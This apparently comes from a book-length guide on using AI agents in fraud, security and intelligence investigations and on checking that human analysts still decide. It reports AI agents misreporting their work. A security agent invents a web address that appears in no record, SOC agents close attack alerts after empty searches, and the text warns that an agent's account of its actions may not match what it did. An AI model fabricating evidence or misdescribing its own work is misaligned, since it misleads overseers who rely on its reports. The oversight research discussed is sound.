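Suppose an investigator opens the approval of a £48,000 payment to the supplier, made with the director's login. The screen could contain these elements, from the list she chooses from to the point where she records a finding:

- **The reading list.** The machine picks batches of 50 documents by score but lists each batch by date, so she benefits from the ranking without seeing where each document stands. Three documents in every batch come at random from the rest of the collection, and nothing marks them out.
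- **The hypotheses.** A line at the top lists the explanations the team is considering: the manager alone, the manager with help, or honest mistakes. It gives the date of the last change and has a space for a new one.
- **The document.** The approval fills most of the screen and opens without a score, flag or highlighting. A plain note tells her that the machine could not read one of its attachments.
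- **Her own judgement.** She presses one key for relevant, not relevant or unsure. At two seconds each, this would add only about 33 hours to 60,000 documents.
- **The machine's view.** This appears after she has answered: "Worth reading: about 4 in 10 documents like this have been relevant." There is no button to accept a whole batch.
- **The source passages.** The screen highlights up to three passages within the document, so she sees the lines around them. One click searches for records that conflict with them.
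- **A disagreement.** If she and the machine differ, she can change her answer or keep it with a one-line reason. For a sample of these documents, a colleague gives a fresh judgement without seeing either view.
- **Evidence for and against.** This panel opens only if she puts the approval in the evidence file. The login supports the idea that the director took part. The director's calendar shows a flight at that hour, which suggests that somebody else may have used the login. If the machine finds nothing for one side, that side stays empty.
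- **Naming a person.** The screen records "the director's login approved the payment" straight away. To change this to "the director approved the payment", she has to attach a second record that doesn't depend on the login, such as a signed form, and note what she did to rule out other users.

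## Letting AI agents gather evidence and draft findings

With the screen just described, the investigator opens each document herself and chooses where to look next. An AI agent is a language model that plans steps and calls tools such as database searches. It can do both tasks for her and draft a report, but she then has to judge an investigation she did not carry out.

### How an agent investigates

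An agent repeats a short cycle. It reads the case, chooses a query, reads the result and uses that to choose the next query, until it has enough for a report or reaches a limit. Suppose the fraud team asks one whether anybody besides the purchasing manager was involved in paying the supplier:

1. It searches the payment system for the supplier and finds 64 payments.
2. It looks up the approvals. The manager's login approved 52 payments and the director's login approved 12.
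3. It searches the director's mailbox for the supplier's name and finds nothing.
4. It checks the company's approval limits and finds that all 12 payments were large enough to need a director.
5. It writes: "The director approved 12 payments as company rules require. There is no evidence of a personal connection to the supplier."

The draft is wrong about the director, even though every record behind it is genuine. The director's emails call the supplier's owner "Chris", and the email about the house sale never mentions the company, so the third search could not have found it. An investigator might well have run the same search, but she would remember what she had typed and might think to try the first name a week later. Someone who reads only the draft sees "no evidence" and can't tell that this rests on one search for one name.

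The agent chose which name to look for and which mailbox to search. It treated an empty result as an answer, dropped the lead and stopped. A reader of the finished report would not see these as decisions. The stopping point may not depend on the case, because engineers often cap the number of searches an agent can make.

An early mistake also affects the steps that follow. If an agent takes eight steps, each with a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all eight are sound is about 66%. Agents do recover from some mistakes, but only when a later result reveals them. With the degrees of automation recommended earlier for the fraud case, an investigator chose each next step. An agent makes that choice itself, perhaps dozens of times, so a team that uses one needs a way to inspect those choices.

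### An agent in a university security centre

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of such an agent in daily use. It describes 14 months of fieldwork in the security centre of a large university. Two doctoral students joined the centre as first-line analysts, worked regular shifts, and built an agent, the Companion, based on the job they had learnt. Most of their colleagues were also students, working 10 to 20 hours a week.

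For a typical alert, an analyst had to find out whether an outside internet address was known to be malicious, which internal address had contacted it, which device held that internal address at the time, and who owned the device. Each lookup depended on the result of the one before, and analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs. The Companion made these lookups itself and drafted a report in the centre's usual format. It ran on a small open-weight model inside the centre so that sensitive details, such as device names and owners' identities, stayed on the network, though it still queried external services about outside addresses.

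The agent's tools were read-only, so it could not close a ticket, disable an account or change anything else in the centre's systems. The researchers conclude that a run that goes wrong only wastes an investigation. The run itself cannot harm the systems, but an analyst who signs a wrong draft may leave an intruder inside the network.

Analysts with at least six months' experience could use the Companion if they wished during the last four months. Six of them used it on the 108 tickets that the researchers studied:

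| What the analyst did with the draft | Tickets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reused its text, wholly or partly | 98 | 91% |
| Reached the same verdict | 72 | 67% |
| Kept its recommendation | 74 | 69% |

Analysts rarely edited the drafts much. The researchers scored how similar each final report was to its draft. A report written from scratch would still score about 50%, because it mentions the same addresses and devices. The score was 95% or more on 59 tickets and below 75% on 28. Analysts often kept the whole investigation and deleted only the recommended action.

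### Why analysts began to use it

At first the Companion described its lookups in words. The descriptions were correct, but analysts would not rely on them, and one repeated every query by hand. The analysts were used to attaching screenshots to their reports, so the researchers made the software capture the page behind each lookup. The model handled only text and could not have produced the image, so a screenshot showed that the result was real.

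Analysts used the Companion on three tickets in the four weeks before this change and on 105 in the nine weeks after it. They kept at least some of its screenshots on 90% of those 105. In the last four weeks measured, about 48% of the centre's tickets went through it. Banstola and colleagues conclude that easy verification was the key to adoption. The timing supports this, though analysts were also getting used to the tool, and three tickets are too few for a proper comparison.

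A screenshot can confirm that a lookup returned what the draft reports, but not that the agent ran the right lookup. Internal addresses pass from one device to another, so a query for the wrong hour would produce a genuine screenshot naming the wrong student. Screenshots also don't show which searches the agent failed to run.

The estimate of time saved rests on three analysts, who handled 100 of the 108 tickets:

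| Analyst | Own estimate for working by hand | Median time with the Companion | Saving the analyst reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 10 to 20 minutes | 9.9 minutes | About half |
| A3 | About 15 minutes, or up to an hour for a novel ticket | 7.6 minutes | About 40% |
| A5 | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex | 20.6 minutes | 10 minutes per ticket |

From these figures the researchers estimate a saving of 30 to 50% for the heaviest users. But nobody timed the analysts working by hand, and the analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion, so they may have picked ones that suited it. The measured times also include interruptions, which makes the Companion look slower than it was. The third analyst either took on harder tickets or saved nothing. A centre could get a firmer number by randomly assigning incoming tickets to the Companion or to manual work and timing both, though the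 researchers considered controlled experiments infeasible in a working centre.

### Whether reuse shows good judgement

A reuse rate of 91% could mean that the analysts recognised that the drafts were good, or that they accepted drafts regardless of quality. The study has evidence for both readings.

The analysts clearly did not accept everything, since they changed the verdict on a third of the tickets. When the Companion invented a suspicious web address that appeared in no record, an analyst caught it by asking where it had come from. In 15 cases, analysts closed an alert about a particular kind of network tunnel that the Companion had labelled uncertain, because they knew that students often set up such tunnels for their own projects. The tool was unofficial and analysts used it at their own risk, which probably kept them careful. Banstola and colleagues point out that this may change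 if management approves the tool.

Other findings are less reassuring. Analysts sent a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets, and towards the end one said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." When the researchers offered new standing instructions that changed only the report's layout, the median reuse score was 94%, compared with 70% under the original instructions. The tickets were different, but a score that can change this much with layout is a poor guide to the quality of an investigation.

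The direction of the changes matters more. Of the 36 verdicts that analysts altered, the Companion had called 28 uncertain and 8 malicious. The published counts imply that analysts accepted all 38 of its benign verdicts. They raised only two verdicts to malicious and never added an action that the Companion had not proposed. In a queue where nearly every alert is harmless, all 38 benign verdicts may have been right. But any attack that the Companion missed would be among them, and no independent analyst rechecked those tickets.

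Earlier research on chatbots cannot settle the question, because analysts who type each query still choose where the inquiry goes. Singh and colleagues analysed 3,090 queries that 45 security analysts put to language models over ten months. According to Banstola and colleagues, the analysts mostly wanted help interpreting technical data and polishing their writing, and they kept the decisions for themselves. Analysts who use an agent can still make the final decision while the agent makes most of the choices that lead up to it.

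### How agents miss attacks

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, October 2026) reports a benchmark of 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from a staged attack. Each test began with a single alert, and the agent had to search the network's logs before closing the alert or escalating it. The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent, all using GPT-4.1. The best missed 40% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70%.

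The researchers read the agents' search records and found three patterns:

- **Empty searches counted as innocence.** One design dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, and 30% when at least one search returned a record. Harder alerts may produce more empty searches, so this is a correlation. But none of the designs checked whether the agent had searched enough to conclude anything.
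- **Self-review spoiled right answers.** One design reread its own work and corrected 16 errors, but turned 79 right answers into wrong ones. Another corrected 25 and spoiled 132. Much of the time, the first of these found no new evidence and merely reinterpreted what it had.
- **Closing took no more work than escalating.** An escalated alert goes to a person, while a closed one may never be seen again. Yet four of the five designs had found fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one.

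The attacks an agent missed depended a good deal on its design. Only 26 of the 225 attack alerts were missed by all five agents. A centre that ran all five and escalated whatever any of them flagged would have caught 88% of the attack alerts, but it would also have escalated 143 false alarms.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system to avoid these failures. One agent gathers evidence and commits to an answer. A second agent challenges the answer without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. Closing an alert requires either evidence of a harmless explanation or a reasonably complete search. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18% of all alerts to people.

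The gain in attacks caught came from how the first agent gathered evidence, not from the debate between the agents. The third agent overruled the first 31 times, always to cancel a false alarm, and never reinstated an attack that the first agent had dismissed. The first agent's evidence gathering may have helped because it is instructed to treat an empty search as a gap still to fill.

The score should be treated with caution because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two web-server rules that no harmless alert in the sample had triggered. Escalating those two kinds of alert and closing everything else would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than the new system. The researchers had also used other alerts from the same staged attack to adjust the system's instructions. In a second scenario, with the instructions unchanged, it caught 19 of 20 attack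 alerts.

It missed the twentieth because the first agent's query was too narrow. The agent searched for a web path that occurred only once in a long sweep, found only the original alert, and closed it. The other two agents agreed because they read only what the first had collected. A human supervisor who reviews an agent's evidence file also sees only what the agent collected.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models would probably score better. Even so, the benchmark and the university study both suggest that a team with limited time for checking should spend more of it on drafts with a benign verdict. The agents' most serious failure was wrongly dismissing an alert, and the analysts accepted every benign verdict.

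### Wider questions than an alert

An agent investigating a security alert has a narrow question to answer. In the fraud inquiry or a political assessment, it also has to work out which facts belong together and which explanations to consider, and there is less evidence on how well agents do this.

In the test on a fictional terrorist plot, GPT-4 covered more of the hypotheses than untrained people did but far fewer of the facts. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that people could lead the gathering while the model combines and interprets the evidence. The university centre divided the work the other way round, with some success. The difference probably lies in how easily someone can check each part of the work. The Companion fetched records from databases and attached them, whereas GPT-4 paraphrased documents and lost the details. A team can reasonably let an agent gather evidence when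 the agent returns the evidence itself instead of a description of it.

Summaries have the same weakness. In a study with 18 analysts, Kramer and colleagues tested language models on summarizing 50 real security incidents. Banstola and colleagues report that, in this test, summaries the model wrote alone often left out critical details or introduced errors, while those the analysts and model wrote together saved effort and were easier to read.

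The closest evidence on current models comes from the research group Epoch AI, which tests them on its own staff's tasks, such as planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models averaged 65% against the standard expected of human work. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%. On research tasks the models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings.

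These are not investigations, but picking out the key findings is much of what an investigator does when writing a report. Because scores change this much between model versions, a team should run its own test on closed cases shortly before relying on an agent.

An older tool, CISpaces, makes the analyst's reasoning visible. The analyst maps which evidence supports or contradicts each claim, and the software identifies which explanations are compatible. It also records where each piece of information came from. In *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2022), professional analysts who tried the tool rated it well for robustness and for confidence in the analysis. One described a robust analysis as having an "audit trail of the conclusion and how it was developed". These ratings are opinions about a prototype and don't measure whether the analysts'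 conclusions were more often right.

The main complaint was about time, and one analyst thought that drawing the maps would increase the time required tenfold. An agent could now draw such a map in minutes. But another analyst valued the tool as a "forcing function" that made people structure their analysis, and analysts who receive a finished map don't have to do that. A sensible compromise is for the agent to fill in the sources and the analyst to draw the links between evidence and conclusion.

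The record of sources would be worth keeping in any case. An analyst told Toniolo and colleagues that the same piece of information often appears in several reports and looks like several pieces. An agent that finds three emails about the director's quarrel with the head of audit may cite all three, even though two repeat the first.

### Drafting a key judgement

Intelligence agencies are planning to use agents on a larger scale. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports an April 2026 speech by Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director. Ellis said that in the previous year the agency had more than 300 AI projects and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He said analysts will get AI "coworkers" in the coming years, and officers will manage teams of agents within a decade. He promised that a coworker "won't do the thinking for our analysts", though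 it would help them draft their key judgements.

A key judgement is the sentence or two at the top of a report that answers the reader's question. For the fraud inquiry it might read, "The purchasing manager probably ran the fraud alone, and the director approved the payments in good faith." Whoever writes this has decided that the payments were fraudulent, that the director is innocent and that "probably" is the right word. They have also left out the possibility that someone else used the director's login.

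Ellis's claim has some merit. An analyst who has spent a month on the case may know exactly what she thinks and want help putting it clearly. Senior officials routinely sign papers their staff have drafted. In the university centre, analysts who kept the Companion's text often rejected its verdict, so people can evidently use a draft without adopting its conclusion.

But those analysts were judging familiar kinds of alerts, and they could replace the verdict in a few words. In a political assessment or a fraud report, the conclusion also shapes which evidence the draft includes and in what order. Deleting "in good faith" from the sentence about the director would still leave five pages arranged to support that claim. A senior official can also ask a human drafter what they left out and why. An agent will answer the same question, but its answer may not describe what it did.

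An assistant can draft the judgement without doing the analyst's thinking only if she has already reached a conclusion from the evidence. If it drafts first, it does at least some of that thinking for her, and she can do that part herself only by going back to the evidence.

Writers in the CIA's journal disagree about how fast to go. In December 2025, *Emergent Intelligence*, by Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, urged the agency to start research and development immediately, while accepting that its ideas rely on substantial advances in AI. Two of the three are AI and digital strategists at the agency, and the third is a retired colleague. In June the journal carried the warning that analysts may give fluent drafts too much weight. In September, Edmondson, a naval intelligence analyst, argued in *Judgment Under Tempo* that systems which reward speed and readability gradually make deep understanding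 harder to sustain, and that the damage rarely shows up as an immediate error.

Edmondson makes this case in an essay, without measurements. Suppose an analyst who wrote two reports in a 40-hour week starts producing six with an agent's help. The time for each falls from 20 hours to under seven. If the agent does 13 hours of routine work on each report, nothing is lost. If it does only eight, the analyst spends five fewer hours reading and thinking, and the reports will look just as good. One of the university analysts said that the Companion freed time to go deeper into a ticket, but whether that continues depends on how many tickets the manager expects.

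The Cipher Brief's *After the intelligence cycle* makes the boldest proposal, and it comes from outside the agency. It argues for rebuilding analysis around AI, with handling sources and reaching judgements combined in a single operation, and expects this to make accuracy measurable for the first time. Measuring accuracy is a good aim, but an agency can do it without merging the two steps, by recording its probabilities and checking them against what happened. Merging them would also leave a reader who doubts a judgement with no separate record of the sources to check.

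### A working procedure

The following procedure is for a report that somebody will act on. Nobody has tested it as a whole, though most of its parts are meant to prevent a failure described above.

1. **The analyst sets the question and the rival hypotheses.** Before the agent starts, the lead investigator writes down four explanations: the manager acted alone, the director took part, somebody else used the director's login, or the payments were honest mistakes. Under each she notes what she would expect to find if it were true. The agent may add hypotheses but not remove any.
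2. **The agent works within fixed limits.** It can read only what the company's lawyer has authorised, and can change nothing. It may not write "no evidence" after an empty search. It has to try other names and dates, then state what it searched.
3. **The software logs every query and every dropped lead.** It records empty searches and failed ones separately, since a search that crashed is no evidence of anything.
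4. **Each claim links to its source.** The link opens the full record, not an extract. A claim without a link comes out of the draft until somebody finds one.
5. **The analyst writes or rebuilds the conclusion.** She reads the evidence and the log, writes her own key judgement with its level of confidence, and only then opens the agent's version. If she has already seen it, she sets it aside and works from the evidence towards a conclusion again.
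6. **The report tells its reader what the machine contributed.**

The log is the part that teams are most likely to skip. For the fraud inquiry, a few lines of it might look like this:

| Query | Result | What the agent did next | Investigator's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name in the director's mailbox | Nothing found | Tried the owner's surname | Sensible |
| Owner's surname in the same mailbox | Nothing found | Marked an open gap | Try first names, including "Chris" |
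| Director's calendar on the 12 approval dates | Abroad on three | Noted that somebody else may have used the login | Ask where the login came from |
| Director's private phone records | Not authorised | Stopped and asked | Lawyer to decide |
| Voice messages | 312 files unreadable | Left them out | Listen to those from the approval dates |

The second line would have saved the inquiry. An investigator who spends 15 seconds on each line can read 60 lines in 15 minutes, which is much faster than repeating the searches.

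The program that runs the searches should write the log, because a model's account of its own work may be wrong. In the system Tsegai and colleagues built, the component that queries the logs contains no language model and adds each result to a record that no agent can overwrite. The reasons for dropping a lead must still come from the model, so the investigator should treat them as claims to check.

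The procedure uses up some of the time that the agent saves. Suppose the fraud report would take 50 hours by hand. With the agent, it might take 25: 2 hours on the question and hypotheses, 3 on the log and the gaps in it, 12 on checking 240 cited records at three minutes each, and 8 on writing. Only tidying up the agent's draft might take 5 hours, and a manager who compares nothing but the hours will prefer that.

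For a routine security ticket, following the full procedure would take longer than resolving the ticket. The analyst can instead look at the agent's evidence, choose a verdict with one key and then see the agent's verdict. The centre would keep the complete log for every ticket, and somebody would read the logs for a sample of the tickets closed as harmless.

### Telling the reader what the machine did

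A company board or minister reading the finished report cannot see any of this work. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines what such readers need. The researchers did the study for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. They interviewed analysts and officials and ran a simulated crisis with senior decision-makers.

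The decision-makers scrutinised AI findings more closely than they normally would other sources. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why, and wanted other evidence to support its findings. Their technical knowledge varied widely. Those who had it dominated the discussion, and one participant felt they knew too little about AI to decide.

Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend disclosing AI use in layers, with a report that everyone can read and technical details, such as error rates, available on request. They do not want every use labelled, because details about a minor tool could confuse readers or lead them to give it too much weight. Most participants thought a final report needed little more than a statement that AI had been used, since the analyst remains responsible for weighing the AI's limitations.

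That is probably too little once agents draft findings. "This report used AI" could mean that a machine corrected the spelling or that it picked the suspect. A better test is whether a main judgement would change if the machine's contribution turned out to be wrong. If so, the label belongs next to that judgement. In the fraud report it might read:

> An AI agent searched the payment records and 200 mailboxes and found the link between the director and the supplier's owner. An investigator confirmed the link in the property register. Investigators wrote the conclusions. The agent could not read 312 voice messages, and investigators have listened to 40 of them.

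This also shows the board where the investigation might be incomplete, which a confidence rating would not. Hughes and colleagues suggest combining a model's accuracy and consistency into one such rating for the analyst. That may work for a system with one fixed task, like matching voices. An agent does something different in every case, so its average record is little help in judging whether it searched for "Chris".

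Labels should not remove the analyst's own doubts. The university analysts deleted the Companion's stated uncertainty from 26 tickets, often with good reason, because they knew their network. The same edit can do great harm in a report to a government. Toniolo and colleagues recall the British inquiry into the Iraq war, which found that official statements had used intelligence in a way that conveyed certainty without acknowledging its limitations. If the analyst removes a doubt the agent raised, she should record in the file what she knew that settled it.

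The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* describes platforms that are beginning to let policymakers explore intelligence for themselves, so some may soon do so without a finished report. Each answer would then need its own label, including whether an analyst had checked it. The agency should also record who received which answer. If it discovers in June that the agent has been confusing two companies since March, it can then tell everyone who received an affected answer.

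## Checking in use that the analyst still decides

Once the system is running, the team has to check whether its investigators still make up their own minds. A report can truthfully state that an investigator confirmed a link even if she pressed the key without opening the records, and her signature would look the same if she had opened them.

### Why a signature or an override rate proves little

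Control rooms had this problem long before AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes managers who made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention to a machine that rarely went wrong, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Many teams instead measure how often people overrule the machine. Suppose the fraud team's machine makes 1,000 suggestions, 20 of them wrong, and the investigators overrule 20. That 2% override rate is ideal if they overruled the 20 wrong ones, because every final answer is then right. If they overruled 20 right ones, 40 final answers are wrong, twice as many as the machine would have got wrong alone. A manager who sees only the override rate cannot tell which happened.

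*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual paper on software security, recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. This catches the worst case, in which somebody never overrules a machine known to make mistakes and so is not reviewing its work. But the two rates can match even when investigators overrule the machine in the wrong places, as in the second case above. A high override rate can mislead in the same way, since it may only mean that investigators want to look independent.

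### What to record

The team needs to measure separately how often investigators accept correct suggestions and how often they accept wrong ones. Recording what investigators did before accepting also helps.

| Measure | How to collect it | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right suggestions | Use items whose answers the team knows | Investigators reject many of them | Easy items flatter everybody |
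| Acceptance of wrong suggestions | Plant errors, and trace real ones that come to light | Investigators accept most of them | Real errors that nobody notices never enter the count |
| Time per item | Log the time from opening an item to deciding | Wrong suggestions take no longer than right ones | Experts are quick, and people leave screens open |
| Sources opened before acceptance | Log which records the investigator opened | She accepts links without opening either record | Opening a record is not reading it |
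| Searches the machine did not suggest | Compare her queries with the machine's proposals | She runs none for weeks | Some cases need none |
| Agreement with a blind second analyst | Give a random sample to a colleague who sees neither view | She agrees with the machine far more than the colleague does | Both may share a mistaken hypothesis |

Speed is the easiest of these to misread. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested ways of showing people what an AI agent had done. With a new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. If investigators start spending less time per item, the display may have improved or they may be checking less carefully. Comparing each investigator's times on right and wrong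 suggestions is more informative, because someone who is checking should slow down when the records don't fit the suggestion.

Agreement between analysts can also be misleading when relevant items are rare. Two analysts who each mark 95% of alerts as harmless would agree on about 90% of them even if they chose at random. The team should judge agreement on the alerts that at least one analyst called suspicious.

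The second analyst can also reveal how much the suggestion influenced the first. If analysts who see the machine's suggestion agree with it on 96% of documents, and those who don't see it agree on 82%, the suggestion has probably changed about one answer in seven. Someone can then examine a few dozen of the disagreements to find out whether the changes were improvements. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) introduced blind second examinations of this kind for firearms evidence.

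When a real error comes to light, the team should trace it back to the person who accepted it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a record that would suit investigators too. For each piece of AI output, it covers whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with that review, how serious any defects were and how long they took to surface. If an investigator accepts a false link in March and a bank clerk exposes it in September, the team can learn more about the quality of the review from that error than from the investigator's signature.

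Supervisors should treat these records as a reason to look at somebody's work, not as targets. An investigator who knows that her manager counts the records she opens can open them without reading them. Keeping these usage records is also a form of employee monitoring, so the company's lawyer should approve it beforehand.

### Testing with planted errors

Most wrong suggestions never come to light, so the team has to create some. Say it shows investigators 100 suggestions that it has deliberately made wrong, mixed in with their ordinary work, and they reject 62. The 95% range for their true catch rate is:

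0.62 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100) = 0.62 ± 0.095

So the true catch rate is roughly between 52% and 72%. If 200 of the machine's 10,000 suggestions are wrong, the investigators would let through about 76 of them, or perhaps anywhere from 56 to 96. With 25 planted errors the margin would be 19 points either way, and with 400 it would be about 5.

The test also needs correct suggestions with known answers, because an investigator who rejected everything would catch all 100 planted errors. If she also rejects 30 of 100 correct suggestions, her caution may do the team more harm than good, by the calculation used earlier for the three-arm trial.

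A total can hide a serious weakness. The 62 errors caught might include 45 of the 50 harmless documents wrongly flagged but only 17 of the 50 relevant documents left unflagged. The investigators would then be correcting most of the false flags but missing most of the relevant documents that the machine had failed to flag.

Omissions are hard for machines to catch as well. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The other seven were all places where Litvak had deleted information. A fraud team should therefore plant omissions too, such as a draft summary that leaves out the director's flight on the day of an approval, and should not rely on a second machine to catch omissions.

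A low catch rate has several possible causes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes effective oversight as depending on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. If the screen doesn't show the bank record that contradicts a link, training the investigators won't help. If they spot the error but have to fill in a two-page form to reject it, the team should shorten the form.

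### What airports and crime laboratories have learned

For decades, airport X-ray systems have tested screeners during live work by projecting stored images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of passengers' bags and recording whether the screener reacts. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at one European airport.

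The researchers found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences in performance. This held only when the images were hard enough for screeners to miss more than a tenth of them. A reliability of 0.7 is adequate for comparing groups, but the researchers recommend at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, before a score has consequences for anyone. By the formula they tested, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images per screener, and reaching 0.9 would take about 390.

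A fraud team that spreads 100 planted errors evenly over ten investigators can measure how well the team catches them, but not how well each investigator does. Someone who catches six out of ten might have a true catch rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%.

The scores also predicted how well screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. This is good evidence that planted errors can separate stronger from weaker reviewers, but it does not show that reviewers catch real threats at the same rate. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring how often people override deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents, but warns that such tests plausibly overstate real detection because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

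Crime laboratories have tried to remove that suspicion. Houston's laboratory sends made-up samples through its normal workflow as if they were real evidence. Analysts completed 901 of these between 2015 and 2018 and recognised only 51 as tests (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). A separate quality division prepares the samples and knows the expected answers. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* points out that other laboratories may have no such division, and a small fraud team won't have one either. The team could ask an auditor or a colleague from another inquiry to prepare the tests.

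Bainbridge warned against planting errors, because artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators stop trusting it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends planting faults to keep reviewers in the habit of checking. Airport practice suggests a way to maintain both trust and the habit of checking. Airports plant threats in only 1% to 4% of bags and, as soon as the screener responds, tell her the threat was planted, so that it need not affect her opinion of the machine. A fraud team should likewise publish the machine's real error rate, excluding planted errors.

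### Keeping planted errors out of live cases

A forged invoice planted in the fraud inquiry could end up in front of a prosecutor. The safest plant is a wrong suggestion attached to a genuine document, so that no false evidence ever exists. The procedure could run as follows:

1. **A custodian outside the team chooses the documents.** Two people have already agreed on the right answer for each, and the custodian keeps the list.
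2. **The software changes only the suggestion on the screen.** It leaves the document alone and stores the false suggestion apart from the case file.
3. **The investigator decides, and the software tells her at once that it was a test.** It then shows the machine's real suggestion and asks her to judge the document again. Airport screeners similarly re-examine the bag without the projected weapon.
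4. **The software blocks the test answer from going any further.** It cannot enter the evidence file, a draft report or the labels that train the filter.
5. **The custodian logs each plant and its removal.** The team can then show a court or the board that none remained.

The team should not plant tests in live work where people can't spare the time, such as when an investigator is about to name a suspect or a security analyst faces an alert that may need action within minutes. The team can test those decisions on closed cases instead, although people will know they are being tested.

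Planting 100 wrong suggestions and 100 right ones among the fraud team's 60,000 documents would add little work, since most investigators would see a test only once in 300 documents. A security analyst who handles 40 alerts a day, one of them with a planted error, would see 100 planted errors in about five months.

### When call workers resisted wrong scores

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on whether people can oversee AI uses artificial checking tasks. A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a rare test of such oversight in real work. Staff at the county's child welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score each case from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" label, and staff could decide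 not to investigate them only with a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some of its inputs. For instance, database queries returned zeros where there should have been a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation.

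The workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it arrived, but chose different ones. Among cases that the correct calculation would label mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They were also less likely to follow the tool when it was wrong:

- **Risk overstated.** Workers investigated 66% of all the cases shown as mandatory, but 57% of those that should not have had the label.
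- **Risk understated.** Among cases shown with a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest.

Social workers then visited the families in the second group and opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with about 15% of the others. This suggests that the call workers had noticed real signs of risk.

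The result is encouraging, but workers still followed more than half of the false mandatory labels. Many of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the study shows less about large errors. The researchers also had no findings for families that social workers did not visit.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers could resist erroneous scores. They had heard the call, and they could open the original records, where the family's history was correct. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool also showed no explanation for its score, and an explanation might have discouraged them from looking further. The researchers could not test any of these reasons, and they ask whether workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well. Access to the original records is the easiest of these conditions for the fraud team to copy, so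 an investigator who sees a score should always be able to open the records behind it.

The workers seem to have corrected individual cases without realising that the tool was broken. A team could find such a fault sooner by pooling its overrides. If five investigators each raise a few low scores for the same kind of payment, none of them has much reason to suspect a fault, but the pattern would be visible in their combined overrides.

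Later disputes were about whether workers should follow even the correct scores. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that if the tool alone had decided, Black children would have been investigated at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children, and that the workers' decisions cut the gap to 9 points. In 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities. The 2020 study counted a worker as resisting an error when she departed from a miscalculated score. If the formula itself was unfair, some departures from correctly calculated scores were improvements too. A fraud team would miss such improvements if it compared overrides only with the scores its tool should have displayed.

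### Whether people lose the skill to check

The call workers had gained their experience before they had the tool, and a team that automates for years may lose that advantage. Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that people retrieve knowledge less easily when they seldom use it, and that they acquire it only by doing the work and seeing the results. She worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

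The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced AI to detect polyps and 648 in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures before the introduction and 22.4% after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

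Margondai and colleagues list the published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly. The Polish researchers still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but other changes over those months could explain it.

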